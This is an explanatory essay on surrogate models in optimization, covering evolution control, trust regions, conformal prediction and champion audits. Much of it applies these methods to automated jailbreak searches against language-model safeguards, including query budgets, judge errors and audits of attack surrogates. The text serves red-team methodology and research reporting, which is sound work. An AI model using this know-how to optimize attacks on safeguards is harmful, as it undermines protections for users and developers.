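The patent application *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002) describes experiments with evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates, change them at random and carry the best ones into the next round, or generation. Jin and Sendhoff trained a neural network to imitate the Ackley function, a standard test problem whose lowest point is at (0, 0). The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the search ended there.

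With two variables, adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minimum. But with 12 variables, adding 450 random points to the existing 1,000 did not help, although the network fitted its training data well. A 12-dimensional box has 4,096 corners, so 450 points cannot cover even the corners.

Jin and Sendhoff therefore mixed surrogate scores with true evaluations, a method they call evolution control. The search can run the true evaluation on some candidates in every generation or on all candidates in some generations. With 12 candidates per generation, picking candidates at random for true evaluation worked only when the search picked at least nine. Picking the ones the surrogate ranked highest worked much better.

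Retraining the network on the new results helped further. With retraining, re-evaluating two candidates per generation was enough to make the reported value of the final design correct, but finding a good design required re-evaluating about six. A few true evaluations can therefore prevent a false claim of success even when they are too few to make the search effective.

A fixed schedule wastes evaluations when the surrogate is accurate and uses too few when it is not. Jin and Sendhoff therefore adjust the schedule after each cycle of generations. Rounded down to a whole number, the number of generations that get true evaluations in the next cycle is

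η = η_min + (E / E_max) × (η_max − η_min)

where E is the surrogate's error on the candidates re-evaluated in the last cycle and E_max is the largest error allowed. Suppose a cycle has ten generations, and between one and ten of them can get true evaluations. An error at 20% of the maximum gives two such generations, and an error at 80% gives eight. The rule assumes that the surrogate will be about as accurate in the next cycle as in the last, which is reasonable only if the search moves in small steps.

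Jin and Sendhoff tested this approach on the design of a turbine blade. The search ran for 185 generations with 874 true simulations, enough for only about 73 generations without a surrogate. The final pressure loss was 0.110, compared with 0.113 for a search with the same number of simulations and no surrogate. They estimate that the surrogate cut computing time by more than 30%, because the search had settled by about generation 120. The saving is modest and comes from a single comparison.

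True evaluations can also show when to replace the surrogate. In *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection*, Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021) searched for the most useful set of input variables for a predictive model, using models trained on a small part of the data as surrogates. At regular intervals, the search re-evaluated its best candidate with a model trained on all the data. If the true score had stopped improving, the search switched to a surrogate trained on more data. On 14 datasets, it reached near-optimal solutions about three times as fast as a search without surrogates. Timm and colleagues' screening of jailbreaks similarly uses more queries only on candidates that have passed a smaller test.

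Engineers have not agreed on how many true evaluations a search needs. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, found no clear basis for choosing one control method over another. Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, report that one way of adapting the surrogate's influence gave impressive results in one study but less successful ones in another.

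Attack searches vary just as much in how often they query the target. Probe sampling queries it at every step, while Shah and colleagues' search never did, so it could follow a false optimum to the end.

### Trust regions

A trust region limits how far a search can move before it checks the surrogate against the true function. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization*, adapted the idea from classical optimization to the surrogates that engineers use. Suppose the goal is to minimize f, and the search is at point x. It finds the step d that minimizes the surrogate g within a set radius of x, then computes

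r = [f(x) − f(x + d)] / [f(x) − g(x + d)]

The ratio r is the actual improvement divided by the predicted improvement. The search accepts the step if f decreased. It typically reduces the radius if r is below 0.10, increases it if r is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it about the same.

For example, let f(x) = x², and let the surrogate be the tangent line at the current point. The line has no minimum, so without a limit the search would follow it forever. The search below starts at x = 10 with a radius of 4 and doubles or halves the radius when the rule requires a change.

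| Step | Current x | Radius | Predicted decrease | Actual decrease | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | Move to 6 and double the radius |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 96 | 32 | 0.33 | Move to −2 and keep the radius |
| 3 | −2 | 8 | 32 | −32 | −1.00 | Stay at −2 and halve the radius |

In the third step, the line predicts a large improvement, but the step would overshoot the minimum and end at a higher value. A radius of 4 fails too, and a radius of 2 then takes the search to the minimum at 0. The surrogate is never accurate far from the current point, but the search succeeds because it adjusts the radius within which it relies on the line.

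Alexandrov and colleagues show that, from any starting point, such a search approaches a stationary point of the true function, where the slope is zero. This is usually a local optimum, not necessarily the best one overall. The guarantee requires a smooth true function and a surrogate that matches its value and slope at the current point. A small enough step then always produces an improvement if one is possible.

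Engineers often cannot calculate the slope of the function they are optimizing. *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates* (Booker, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) solved this problem by restricting the search to a grid. The search first tests the points that the surrogate recommends. If none is better than the current design, it tests the neighboring grid points. If those are no better either, it halves the grid spacing.

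Their proof that the search approaches a stationary point holds however inaccurate the surrogate is. A bad surrogate wastes evaluations but cannot stop the search from making progress, because the search moves only when a true evaluation shows an improvement. The proof still requires a smooth function, and the safeguard can take many simulations. For a helicopter blade with 31 design variables, a failed round of neighbor tests takes between 31 and 62.

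*A surrogate management framework using rigorous trust-regions steps* (2011) later combined the two approaches. It shows how a trust-region search can try steps from any surrogate or rule of thumb and still keep its guarantee.

### Expected improvement

Trust regions keep a search close to what it knows, so it can miss a better solution elsewhere. Efficient global optimization, which Jones, Schonlau and Welch introduced in 1998, deliberately tests uncertain candidates as well as promising ones. It chooses them by expected improvement, the rule that Lee and colleagues adapted for their search. For a Gaussian process prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule has an exact formula:

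EI = (μ − s⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − s⁺)/σ

where s⁺ is the best score so far, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. A small increase in σ always raises the expected improvement, at a rate of φ(z), because very good scores become more likely and very bad ones still count as zero.

Suppose the best input so far succeeds 50% of the time. The surrogate predicts 52% for input A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 40% for input B, with a standard deviation of 20. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for A and 4.0 for B, so a search that maximizes expected improvement tests B. Even if B does badly, the result gives the surrogate data in a region where its predictions were uncertain. A search that tested the input with the highest prediction would choose A, as would one that maximized the probability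 of any improvement, which is 84% for A and 31% for B.

The method depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If the surrogate gave B a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 20, B's expected improvement would fall from 4.0 points to 0.04, and the search would probably never test it. An overconfident surrogate can therefore make the search miss a good candidate. Neural networks do not automatically provide a standard deviation, but Jin and Rasheed describe training several networks and using their disagreement as an estimate. This works less well if all the networks make the same mistake.

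### Searching without new evaluations

In offline optimization, the search has only a fixed set of past results and cannot test anything new until it submits its final candidates. Protein designers may work this way because each new test has to be done in a laboratory. An attacker with old logs and little access to the target would be in a similar position. True evaluations cannot correct the surrogate during the search, so the training method has to prevent its worst errors.

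A conservative objective model is a surrogate trained to give low scores to candidates that its data do not support. During training, a program searches the current surrogate for high-scoring candidates and penalizes their scores. The training loss is

average of (g(x) − y)² + α × [average g on the candidates found − average g on the data]

where y is the recorded score and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a surrogate has only seen inputs of up to 200 words but predicts that an 800-word input will usually succeed. A flexible surrogate can lower that prediction without fitting its data any worse, so the penalty removes it. The penalty also lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates that really are good. With a large α, the search may find little that improves on its training data.

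Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, explain why good average accuracy is not enough to stop a surrogate from misleading a search. They review proofs that, for some problems, a surrogate can learn nearly all the true values and still be no useful guide to the best candidate. One of these problems, maximum coverage, resembles choosing ten attacks that together succeed on as many requests as possible. A program that can look up the true coverage of any set can get close to the best choice by adding one attack at a time. But when coverage is known only for a reasonable number of randomly sampled sets, no method can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible coverage.

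Qian and colleagues show that a surrogate needs to be accurate only for the candidates that the search considers. For ten choices made one at a time, their formula guarantees at least 65% of the best possible coverage if the surrogate is exact. The guarantee falls to 59% if every prediction during the search is within 1% of the true value, and to 30% if every prediction is within 10%. However, checking this accuracy requires true evaluations of those candidates.

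An earlier result shows that the problem is easier when the data record which items each set covers, and not just how many. Under certain assumptions, a method can then guarantee a fixed share of the best coverage. A red team should therefore record which requests each attack broke as well as its overall success rate.

### Training on rank order

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* defines a surrogate's ranking error as the chance that it scores a near-optimal candidate no higher than a clearly worse one. Low squared error limits this chance, but only weakly when the candidates are close in quality. If near-optimal candidates are better than the rest by at least γ, then

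ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (squared error on near-optimal candidates + squared error on the others)

Suppose γ is 10 percentage points and the surrogate's typical error is 5 points in both groups. The right side is then 400 × (0.0025 + 0.0025) = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no information about the ranking here.

The paper derives a tighter upper limit for surrogates trained on rank order, as long as they rank the training data well and those data are not too different from the candidates that matter. A tighter upper limit does not prove that ranking always works better.

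The paper's own method, DAR, divides the data into the best 20% and the rest, and trains mainly on pairs with one candidate from each group. The researchers tested it on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard set of offline design problems. The table compares it with RaM, an earlier ranking method, and two methods that do not train on rank order. A score of 1 means a design matches the best one in a larger hidden dataset, and average ranks are out of seven methods.

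| Method | Ant-like robot | Four-legged robot | Superconductor | DNA, length 8 | DNA, length 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the training data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Match-OPT | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 4.0 |
| ROOT | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.652 | 3.0 |
| RaM (ranking) | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.514 | 0.982 | 0.675 | 2.6 |
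| DAR (ranking) | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 | 1.6 |

The two ranking methods have the best average ranks, but their advantage is small. DAR and RaM differ by at most 0.011 on any task, which is less than RaM's reported variation. Each score is the best true result among 128 designs the method proposed, so the benchmark does not show how good the surrogate's first choice is. An attacker would have to send 128 candidates to the target to select the best one in the same way.

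The researchers also state the limits of their approach. When they trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs, ranking errors increased with distance from the training data. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions if the best designs are far from anything in the data. They did not study methods that refuse to recommend a candidate when the evidence is too weak. Their theory also assumes that the search will find the surrogate's highest-scoring candidate, which may not happen in practice.

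### Which remedies work for safeguards?

Engineers developed these methods mostly for numerical designs and simulations they could trust. Language model safeguards differ in four ways, and none of the methods handles all four.

| Remedy | Text has no obvious distance | Responses are random | The target changes | The judge makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution control | Works | Works if the error measure allows for randomness | Works if the search retests old candidates | Does not help |
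| Trust region | Works only as a rule of thumb | Needs hundreds of tries per step | Works if the search retests the current candidate | Does not help |
| Expected improvement | Needs good embeddings | Works if the surrogate models the randomness | Works if the search discards outdated results | Does not help |
| Conservative surrogate | Works | Works with enough data | Fails | Does not help |
| Training on rank order | Works | Works with enough tries per candidate | Fails | Does not help |

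An engineer can make a wing 1% longer, but a sentence can't be changed by a percentage. Embeddings provide a measure of distance between prompts, but nearby prompts may not have similar success rates. Robey and colleagues found that changing a few characters usually ruins a GCG string, while a complete rewording of an ordinary sentence may work as well as the original. The proofs for trust regions require a smooth function, so they do not apply here.

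An attacker could still limit the number of edits between true evaluations and adjust that limit using r. But checking every neighbor, as Booker and colleagues do, would take far too many evaluations. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 neighbors that differ by one token, compared with at most 62 for the helicopter blade. The attacker could, however, keep Booker and colleagues' rule that the search moves only when a true evaluation shows an improvement.

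*Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) distinguishes random noise from surrogate error. Averaging n independent tries divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. Rerunning a fixed surrogate repeats the same error, so only true evaluations can reveal it.

Noise makes the trust-region ratio unreliable. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts that an edit will raise the success rate from 20% to 30%, and the attacker tries each version 20 times. The new version has a 29% chance of doing no better than the old one, in which case the search would reject a real improvement and shrink the region. Reducing the ratio's standard deviation to 0.25 would take about 590 tries of each version.

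Evolution control handles noise better because it averages errors over many candidates, but the attacker must first subtract the noise's contribution to that error. If each candidate succeeds 20% of the time and is tried once, randomness alone adds 0.16 to the mean squared error, while a surrogate that is off by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01. Without this correction, Jin and Sendhoff's rule would respond almost entirely to the noise.

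**Changing targets.** Offline methods fail when the target changes because they cannot detect an update. The other methods can detect one if they regularly retest candidates that used to work. An input with a 40% success rate has only a 0.6% chance of failing ten times in a row if the target hasn't changed. A trust-region search should retest its current candidate alongside each new one, because otherwise r may compare results from two versions of the target. Expected improvement has a similar problem because the surrogate's uncertainty is lowest for inputs it has already tested, and an update can make its predictions for them wrong without raising that uncertainty.

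All these methods treat the true evaluation as correct. An imperfect automatic judge therefore creates a second kind of false optimum, an input that the judge scores highest but that produces no real harm. Evolution control can make this worse by fitting the surrogate more closely to the judge's errors.

A red team can treat the judge as another surrogate and apply evolution control to it. People would regrade some of the highest-scoring responses in each round, and more of them when their grades often differed from the judge's. Their grades should also replace the judge's in the surrogate's training data. Otherwise the search will keep returning to inputs whose responses people have already found harmless.

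## How can a surrogate be audited for the search it will steer?

Some attackers train a surrogate once and then freeze it, as Fang and colleagues did for their text-to-video attack. Search results don't correct a frozen surrogate, so its user needs to know in advance whether it will pick good candidates. Readers of a published attack also need to know this, but papers usually report a surrogate's accuracy on a random sample of candidates, while a search acts on the few that the surrogate ranks highest.

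### The usual checks

Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, set out the standard checks for engineering surrogates. The most basic is the root mean square error on m candidates that the surrogate did not train on:

RMSE = √((1/m) × Σ (y − g(x))²)

where y is the measured result for candidate x. For yes-or-no predictions they use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

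MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the correct predictions of success and failure, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. This is more informative than accuracy when successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks work, and a surrogate flags 20 attacks, including five that work. Its accuracy is 98%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a surrogate that flags nothing. But its MCC is 0.34, and an attack it flags is 25 times as likely to work as a random one.

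Saves and colleagues also check whether a surrogate's stated uncertainties σ match its actual errors:

|log((1/m) × Σ (y − g(x))²/σ²)|

A result of zero means that the squared errors match the stated variances on average. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 99 have squared errors of half their stated variance, and the top-ranked one has a squared error of 50.5 times its stated variance. The result is zero, even though the surrogate's error on the candidate that the search will pick is about seven times the stated standard deviation.

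| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | The typical error on candidates like the training data | A large error on the one candidate the search picks |
| R² | Whether the predictions beat always guessing the average | The same, and it can be low when errors are small but all candidates are about equally good |
| Cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data | Whether the accuracy came from a lucky split | Errors on new requests or attack methods, unless each split leaves out whole requests or methods |
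| Calibration | Whether predicted probabilities or uncertainties are right on average | Overconfidence at the top that caution elsewhere cancels out |
| Rank correlation | Whether the overall order is right | A bad candidate in first place |

Materials scientists have seen these problems in practice. In *Matbench Discovery*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) compared models that screen crystals for stability before a slow physical simulation. Models with small average errors could still produce many false positives, because a small error can put a crystal near the stability threshold on the wrong side of it. Riebesell and colleagues recommend judging a model by the decisions it leads to and testing it on candidates from the workflow that will use it. Among their first 10,000 picks, the best models found stable crystals up to six times as often as random selection.

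Accuracy can still be a good guide for some kinds of search. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) tested artificial surrogates of different accuracy on six mathematical problems with ten variables. When the surrogate chose which new candidates to evaluate, greater accuracy always improved the result, and the Kendall correlation between accuracy and performance was 1.00 on every problem. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the search mixed true and predicted scores within each generation.

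A surrogate with a low R² can still guide a successful search. In *Energy and Quality of Surrogate-Assisted Search Algorithms* (2025), two searches succeeded with surrogates whose R² values were 0.11 and −0.07, although the surrogates' average errors were only 7% and 3%. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) compared five surrogates and found that even their squared error outside the training data was only weakly related to the quality of the designs they led to.

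### The champion audit

Ma and Zhao propose testing a surrogate on the choices it will make in the search:

1. Draw a pool of N candidates in the same way as the search will.
2. Let the surrogate pick its champion.
3. Run a true evaluation of the champion.
4. Count a failure if the surrogate overrated the champion by more than a tolerance set in advance.
5. Repeat with a new pool.

The share of failures directly estimates how often the surrogate's choices will disappoint.

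An audit of random candidates can give a very different answer. Suppose it finds that the surrogate badly overrates 1% of them. A pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and if these candidates always rank first, the champion fails 63% of the time. More generally, if the surrogate overrates a share p of all candidates,

champion failure rate ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ N × p

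Ma and Zhao prove that the failure rate can reach the first of these limits, so selection can make a rare error up to N times as common. Selection can also make errors less common if the overrated candidates rank too low to win. A random audit cannot distinguish these cases, so a tester who relies on one has to assume the worst case, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most ρ takes on the order of N/ρ true evaluations. A champion audit with no failures takes about ln(1/δ)/ρ true evaluations regardless of pool size, where δ is the accepted chance of approving a bad surrogate.

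The same evaluations can provide a lower bound on the true values of most future champions. In one version, the tester evaluates 120 champions and uses the 12th-lowest true value as the bound. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future champions will fall below it.

A champion audit of this kind does not show whether the pool held a better candidate than the one the surrogate picked. To measure this, Ma and Zhao use a second statistic, q, the probability that one new random candidate beats the champion of a separate pool by more than a margin ε. Each round of estimating q takes two true evaluations, one of the champion and one of the new candidate. The probability that a pool of N candidates contains one better than its champion by more than ε is at most N × q, where q is estimated on pools of N − 1 candidates.

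This guarantee requires many more evaluations. With pools of 100, showing that the surrogate misses a clearly better candidate at most 10% of the time requires an upper limit of 0.1% on q. That takes about 3,000 rounds without such an event, or 5,990 evaluations. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design can do much better in the worst case. The statistic is also strict, because even a perfect surrogate's pick sometimes loses to a new candidate from outside its pool.

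### Tests with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning programs, with 1,152 and 576 options. The third involved choosing among 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks. They trained 432 surrogates, 216 on representative data and 216 on only the worse half of the candidates.

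They then measured how well different checks predicted each surrogate's loss in a search, which is the difference between its champion and the best candidate in a pool of 100. The table gives rank correlations. "Random pairs" is the share of pairs that the surrogate misorders despite a clear difference in true value.

| Task | Training data | q, many rounds | q, 120 rounds | Random pairs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
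| Program settings, first task | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Program settings, first task | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Program settings, second task | Representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Program settings, second task | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Image networks | Representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Image networks | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

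The champion statistic q did best in every row. As Ma and Zhao acknowledge, this is partly by design, because q measures almost the same thing as the outcome it predicts. The more useful result is that 120 rounds are enough to beat R². But those rounds take 240 true evaluations, more than the 40 to 160 used to train each surrogate for the first two tasks.

The clearest evidence against random audits comes from two surrogates that Ma and Zhao trained with ridge regression on the same kind of data. In random audits, the first overrated 24.7% of candidates and the second 25.2%. Yet with pools of 1,000, the first surrogate's champion never failed and the second's always did. A developer therefore cannot audit one surrogate and assume that another trained the same way will behave like it.

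One warning sign can be checked using only a surrogate's predictions and its training data. Among 60 ridge regression surrogates, those whose top candidate was unreliable usually predicted a score for it well above any in their training data. This separated them almost perfectly from the other surrogates. The sign did not work for surrogates built from decision trees, so it can supplement an audit but not replace it.

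Ma and Zhao also found that, on the image networks, screening 100 candidates at a time with a reliable surrogate took one twenty-fifth as many true evaluations as random choice to find designs in the top 1%. When the evaluations used for training and auditing were included, a search for 100 such designs took one-fourteenth as many, and the surrogate broke even after about four designs.

None of these tasks involves language models. Each candidate has a fixed set of options and a fixed recorded score, whereas an attack's success varies between responses and the target can be updated. Ma and Zhao have released software for the audit but not yet the code and data for these experiments.

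### Predictions are not measurements

An audit checks the surrogate before the search. Ma and Zhao also give a rule for the search itself. The search may use predictions to choose which candidates to try, and may train on its own predictions without limit. Only true evaluations count as evidence, so its success rates, confidence intervals and decision to stop must be based on them alone.

Suppose attack A never works and attack B always does, but the surrogate predicts the opposite. In each round, a program records the surrogate's prediction for each attack as though it were a test result. The recorded success rates stay at 100% for A and 0% for B, and the confidence intervals shrink as the records grow. The program eventually ranks A above B at any chosen confidence level, even though it has never queried the target.

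If the search follows the rule and uses confidence intervals that remain valid when the search chooses its own tests, its conclusions are correct with the stated probability however bad the surrogate is, and a bad surrogate can only waste evaluations. In Ma and Zhao's first task, a search guided by a good surrogate reached a given quality after 94 true evaluations, while random search needed 204. A search that relied on a biased surrogate without checking it reported a score of 0.43 for a candidate whose true score was 0.34.

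Proving that a candidate is the best in a fixed list takes far more evaluations than finding a good one. When evaluations were noisy, Ma and Zhao needed about 480,000 of them on average to prove that a choice was within 5% of the best of 1,152 options. A red team rarely needs such proof, because it usually wants to show only that an attack works at least some minimum share of the time. That requires repeated tests of just that attack.

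Lee and colleagues' chatbot search follows the rule, because all its reported successes come from the chatbot's actual replies.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a more careful way to use a surrogate's predictions. It uses the surrogate's past errors to calculate a range for the next measured result. In its simplest form, the tester takes n candidates that the surrogate did not train on and computes the over-prediction g(x) − y for each. For a new candidate, the tester subtracts the k-th smallest over-prediction from the surrogate's prediction to get a floor, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The measured result will be at or above this floor with probability at least 1 − α.

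With 99 test candidates and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th-smallest over-prediction is 25 percentage points, a new candidate with a prediction of 70% gets a floor of 45%. The method works however inaccurate the surrogate is, because a worse surrogate gets lower floors. It requires the candidates to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one source. The new candidate's over-prediction then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100.

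The surrogate selects a champion for its high score, so a champion is not a random draw. Ma and Zhao computed floors in this way from 120 random candidates, allowing a 20% chance of error. The floors failed for 12% to 23% of new random candidates, about as often as expected. For champions, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the surrogate. Floors based on 120 champions failed at most 15% of the time.

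Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended the method to candidates that a model helps to choose. They weight each past error by

v(x) = probability that the search proposes x / probability that x appears in the training data

so that errors on the kinds of candidate the search favors count for more. The search itself depends on the training data, which complicates the calculation. For each possible result of the new candidate, the full method adds that result to the data, recomputes the errors and weights, and keeps the result in the range if it does not look unusual. Testers with plenty of data can instead set some aside for calibration, and then one fixed set of weights is enough.

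The range contains the measured result with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any amount of data. This guarantee has four conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one source.
- The relationship between a candidate and its result does not change.
- The search never proposes a candidate that the training source could not have produced.
- The weights are correct.

It is also an average over many repetitions of the whole process, so the range for any particular candidate may be wrong.

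Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, training on 96 to 384 of them at a time. The 90% ranges contained the measured brightness about 90% of the time, and never more than 92.4%. But when the search was aggressive and data were scarce, many ranges covered every possible value. In a second experiment, on proteins for gene therapy, more than 17% of designs from the most aggressive search got an infinite range. An infinite range is useless as a prediction, but the designer can take it as a sign that the search has gone too far from the data.

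*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) shows that ignoring the shift can make lower bounds on candidates' values unreliable. In a simulation with a deliberately overoptimistic surrogate, ordinary 90% lower bounds held for only 41.6% of the proposed candidates, while bounds weighted to account for the shift held for 99%. The weighted method approved 16.7% of the candidates as good enough. Its guarantee applies to a random candidate from the search and may fail for candidates picked afterward for their high bounds. Choi also points out that the guarantee covers a candidate's next measurement, which can differ from the true value when measurements are noisy.

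*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) addresses selection directly. It cites an analysis of drug data in which more than 30% of promising-looking predictions were wrong, although the method's nominal error rate was 1%. To set a range for a winner, the paper's method uses only the calibration candidates that would also have won in its place. In a pool of 100, about one random calibration candidate in 100 would have won. A 90% lower bound needs errors from at least nine such candidates, and finding them takes about 900 calibration candidates. A champion audit gets nine relevant errors from nine true evaluations.

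These methods suit an attack search best when the same generator produces both the calibration prompts and the search's candidates. The guarantee no longer holds if the search moves on to a kind of attack that the generator could not have written.

### A worked audit

Suppose a red team has a frozen surrogate that predicts a success rate of about 60% for its champions. In each round of the audit, the team draws a new harmful request at random and generates 100 candidates for it. The team then sends the champion to the target 20 times, and trusted graders read the responses. The team decides in advance that a champion fails if fewer than 40% of the responses (eight of 20) are real successes.

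If none of 300 champions fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the q that solves (1 − q)^300 = 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If 15 champions fail, the observed rate is 5%. The upper limit is now the q at which 15 or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(300, k) q^k (1 − q)^(300 − k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to 15

This gives about 7.6%, so a team that had promised a failure rate below 5% could not claim to have shown it, even though its observed rate was below 5%.

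The audit takes 300 × 20 = 6,000 target queries. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for champions by testing random candidates, the team would have to test about 30,000 candidates without a failure, which takes about 600,000 queries.

The team would save queries by first testing one response from each of 300 champions, which is enough to compare the average prediction with the actual success rate to within about 6 percentage points. If the predictions average 60% and only 45% of the responses succeed, the surrogate clearly overrates its champions, and the team can skip the full audit.

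With only 20 responses, each test result is also noisy. A champion that truly works 60% of the time has a 2% chance of failing, so 300 such champions would produce about six failures. One that truly works 30% of the time has a 23% chance of passing. The limits above therefore apply to the rate of failing the 20-response test. Champions that truly work 30% of the time or less fail at least 77% of the time, so after 15 failures their share could be as high as 7.6% / 0.77, or about 10%.

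Noise also weakens the floor that Ma and Zhao compute from 120 champions. They allow for it by lowering the floor by

σ × √(2 ln(1/ρ))

where σ measures the noise in each evaluation and ρ is 5% in their version with 120 champions. The allowed share of champions below the floor also rises from 20% to 25%. For an average of 20 yes-or-no verdicts, σ is at most 0.11, so the floor drops by 27 percentage points. With 100 responses per champion, it drops by 12.

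The 300 rounds count as independent only if each uses a different request. If the team instead ran 15 rounds on each of 20 requests, and the surrogate always fails on some requests and never on others, then with no failures the team could conclude only that the surrogate fails on at most 14% of requests. If failures did appear, it would matter whether they were spread across requests or all came from one.

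The audit is worth doing only if the team will use the surrogate many times. Ma and Zhao prove that checking a single close choice takes about as many evaluations as making the choice without a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues' best reported saving for GPT-4o-mini is about 51 queries per request. At that rate, the team would have to use the surrogate for about 120 requests to save as many queries as the audit takes, not counting what it takes to train the surrogate. Some of the audit's queries are not extra work, since every champion that works is also a jailbreak the team has found.

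An audit for missed attacks would be much harder to justify. Pools of 100 need 5,990 evaluations, which at 20 responses each come to about 120,000 queries, as many as Zhang and colleagues used to collect their data for each target. A developer could instead reserve part of the search budget for random candidates. This doesn't provide the same guarantee, but it can find working attacks that the surrogate would have rejected.

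### What voids the result

Ma and Zhao's allowance for noise assumes that errors average to zero, but a judge's errors may all favor the attack by counting harmless responses as harmful. If the judge that labeled the surrogate's training data also grades the audit, the surrogate can pass with no recorded failures even when most of its top-scoring prompts elicit nothing harmful. People therefore need to grade at least a sample of the responses to those prompts.

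Ma and Zhao mention a case from materials science in which evaluation went wrong. Researchers reported that an automated laboratory, guided by a model's rankings, had made dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

The two ridge regression surrogates show why an audit applies only to the exact surrogate that the team tested. If the team then retrains the surrogate on the audit's results, it needs a new audit with new pools. Lee and colleagues' search refits the surrogate after every batch, so an audit would be out of date almost immediately, and a search like this has to rely on its true evaluations.

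When a surrogate fails an audit, the team should start by correcting its highest predictions. In simulations by Ma and Zhao, replacing the top predictions with true values restored failing surrogates after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting randomly chosen candidates had not restored any surrogate after 6,400.

**New candidates.** Changing the generator changes the pools. Ma and Zhao took surrogates that had passed an audit and mixed increasing shares of weak candidates into their pools. The old floors allowed 20% of champions to fall below them, and the share first exceeded that limit when about a fifth of the pool's distribution had changed. Repeating the audits gave 48 new floors, all of which held.

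A search that edits its best candidates changes its own candidate pool every round. Ma and Zhao's guarantees cover only a single choice from a pool, so a team using this kind of search should treat each complete run as one round of the audit, which takes far more queries.

**An updated target.** Ma and Zhao simulated an update to the target by scoring the same image networks on different sets of pictures. They repeated the audit 24 times, with 120 evaluations each time, and every new floor held. The surrogates' overall rank correlation barely changed, so a team monitoring only that number would have missed the update. The test was mild because the old and new scores ranked the networks in nearly the same order. Attacks may not keep their order so closely after a developer adds an output filter.

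### What a paper should report

A reader can check a surrogate's contribution to an attack if the paper gives the following information:

- How the generator produced the candidates, how many were in each pool and how many the search sent to the target.
- Which requests, attack methods and targets appeared in the surrogate's training data, and its accuracy on those that did not.
- The predicted and measured success rates of the champions, with the number of pools, the number of requests, the definition of failure and the upper limit on the failure rate.
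- The measured success rate of random candidates from the same pools, which shows whether the surrogate did better than chance.
- The number of responses per candidate, and the total number of queries for training, auditing and searching.
- Which judge labeled the training data and which graded the audit, with human grades for a sample of the champions' responses.
- The version of the target and the dates of testing, and whether anyone retrained the surrogate or changed the generator after the audit.
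- The responses from the target, or at least their grades, so that others can recompute the success rates without using any predictions.
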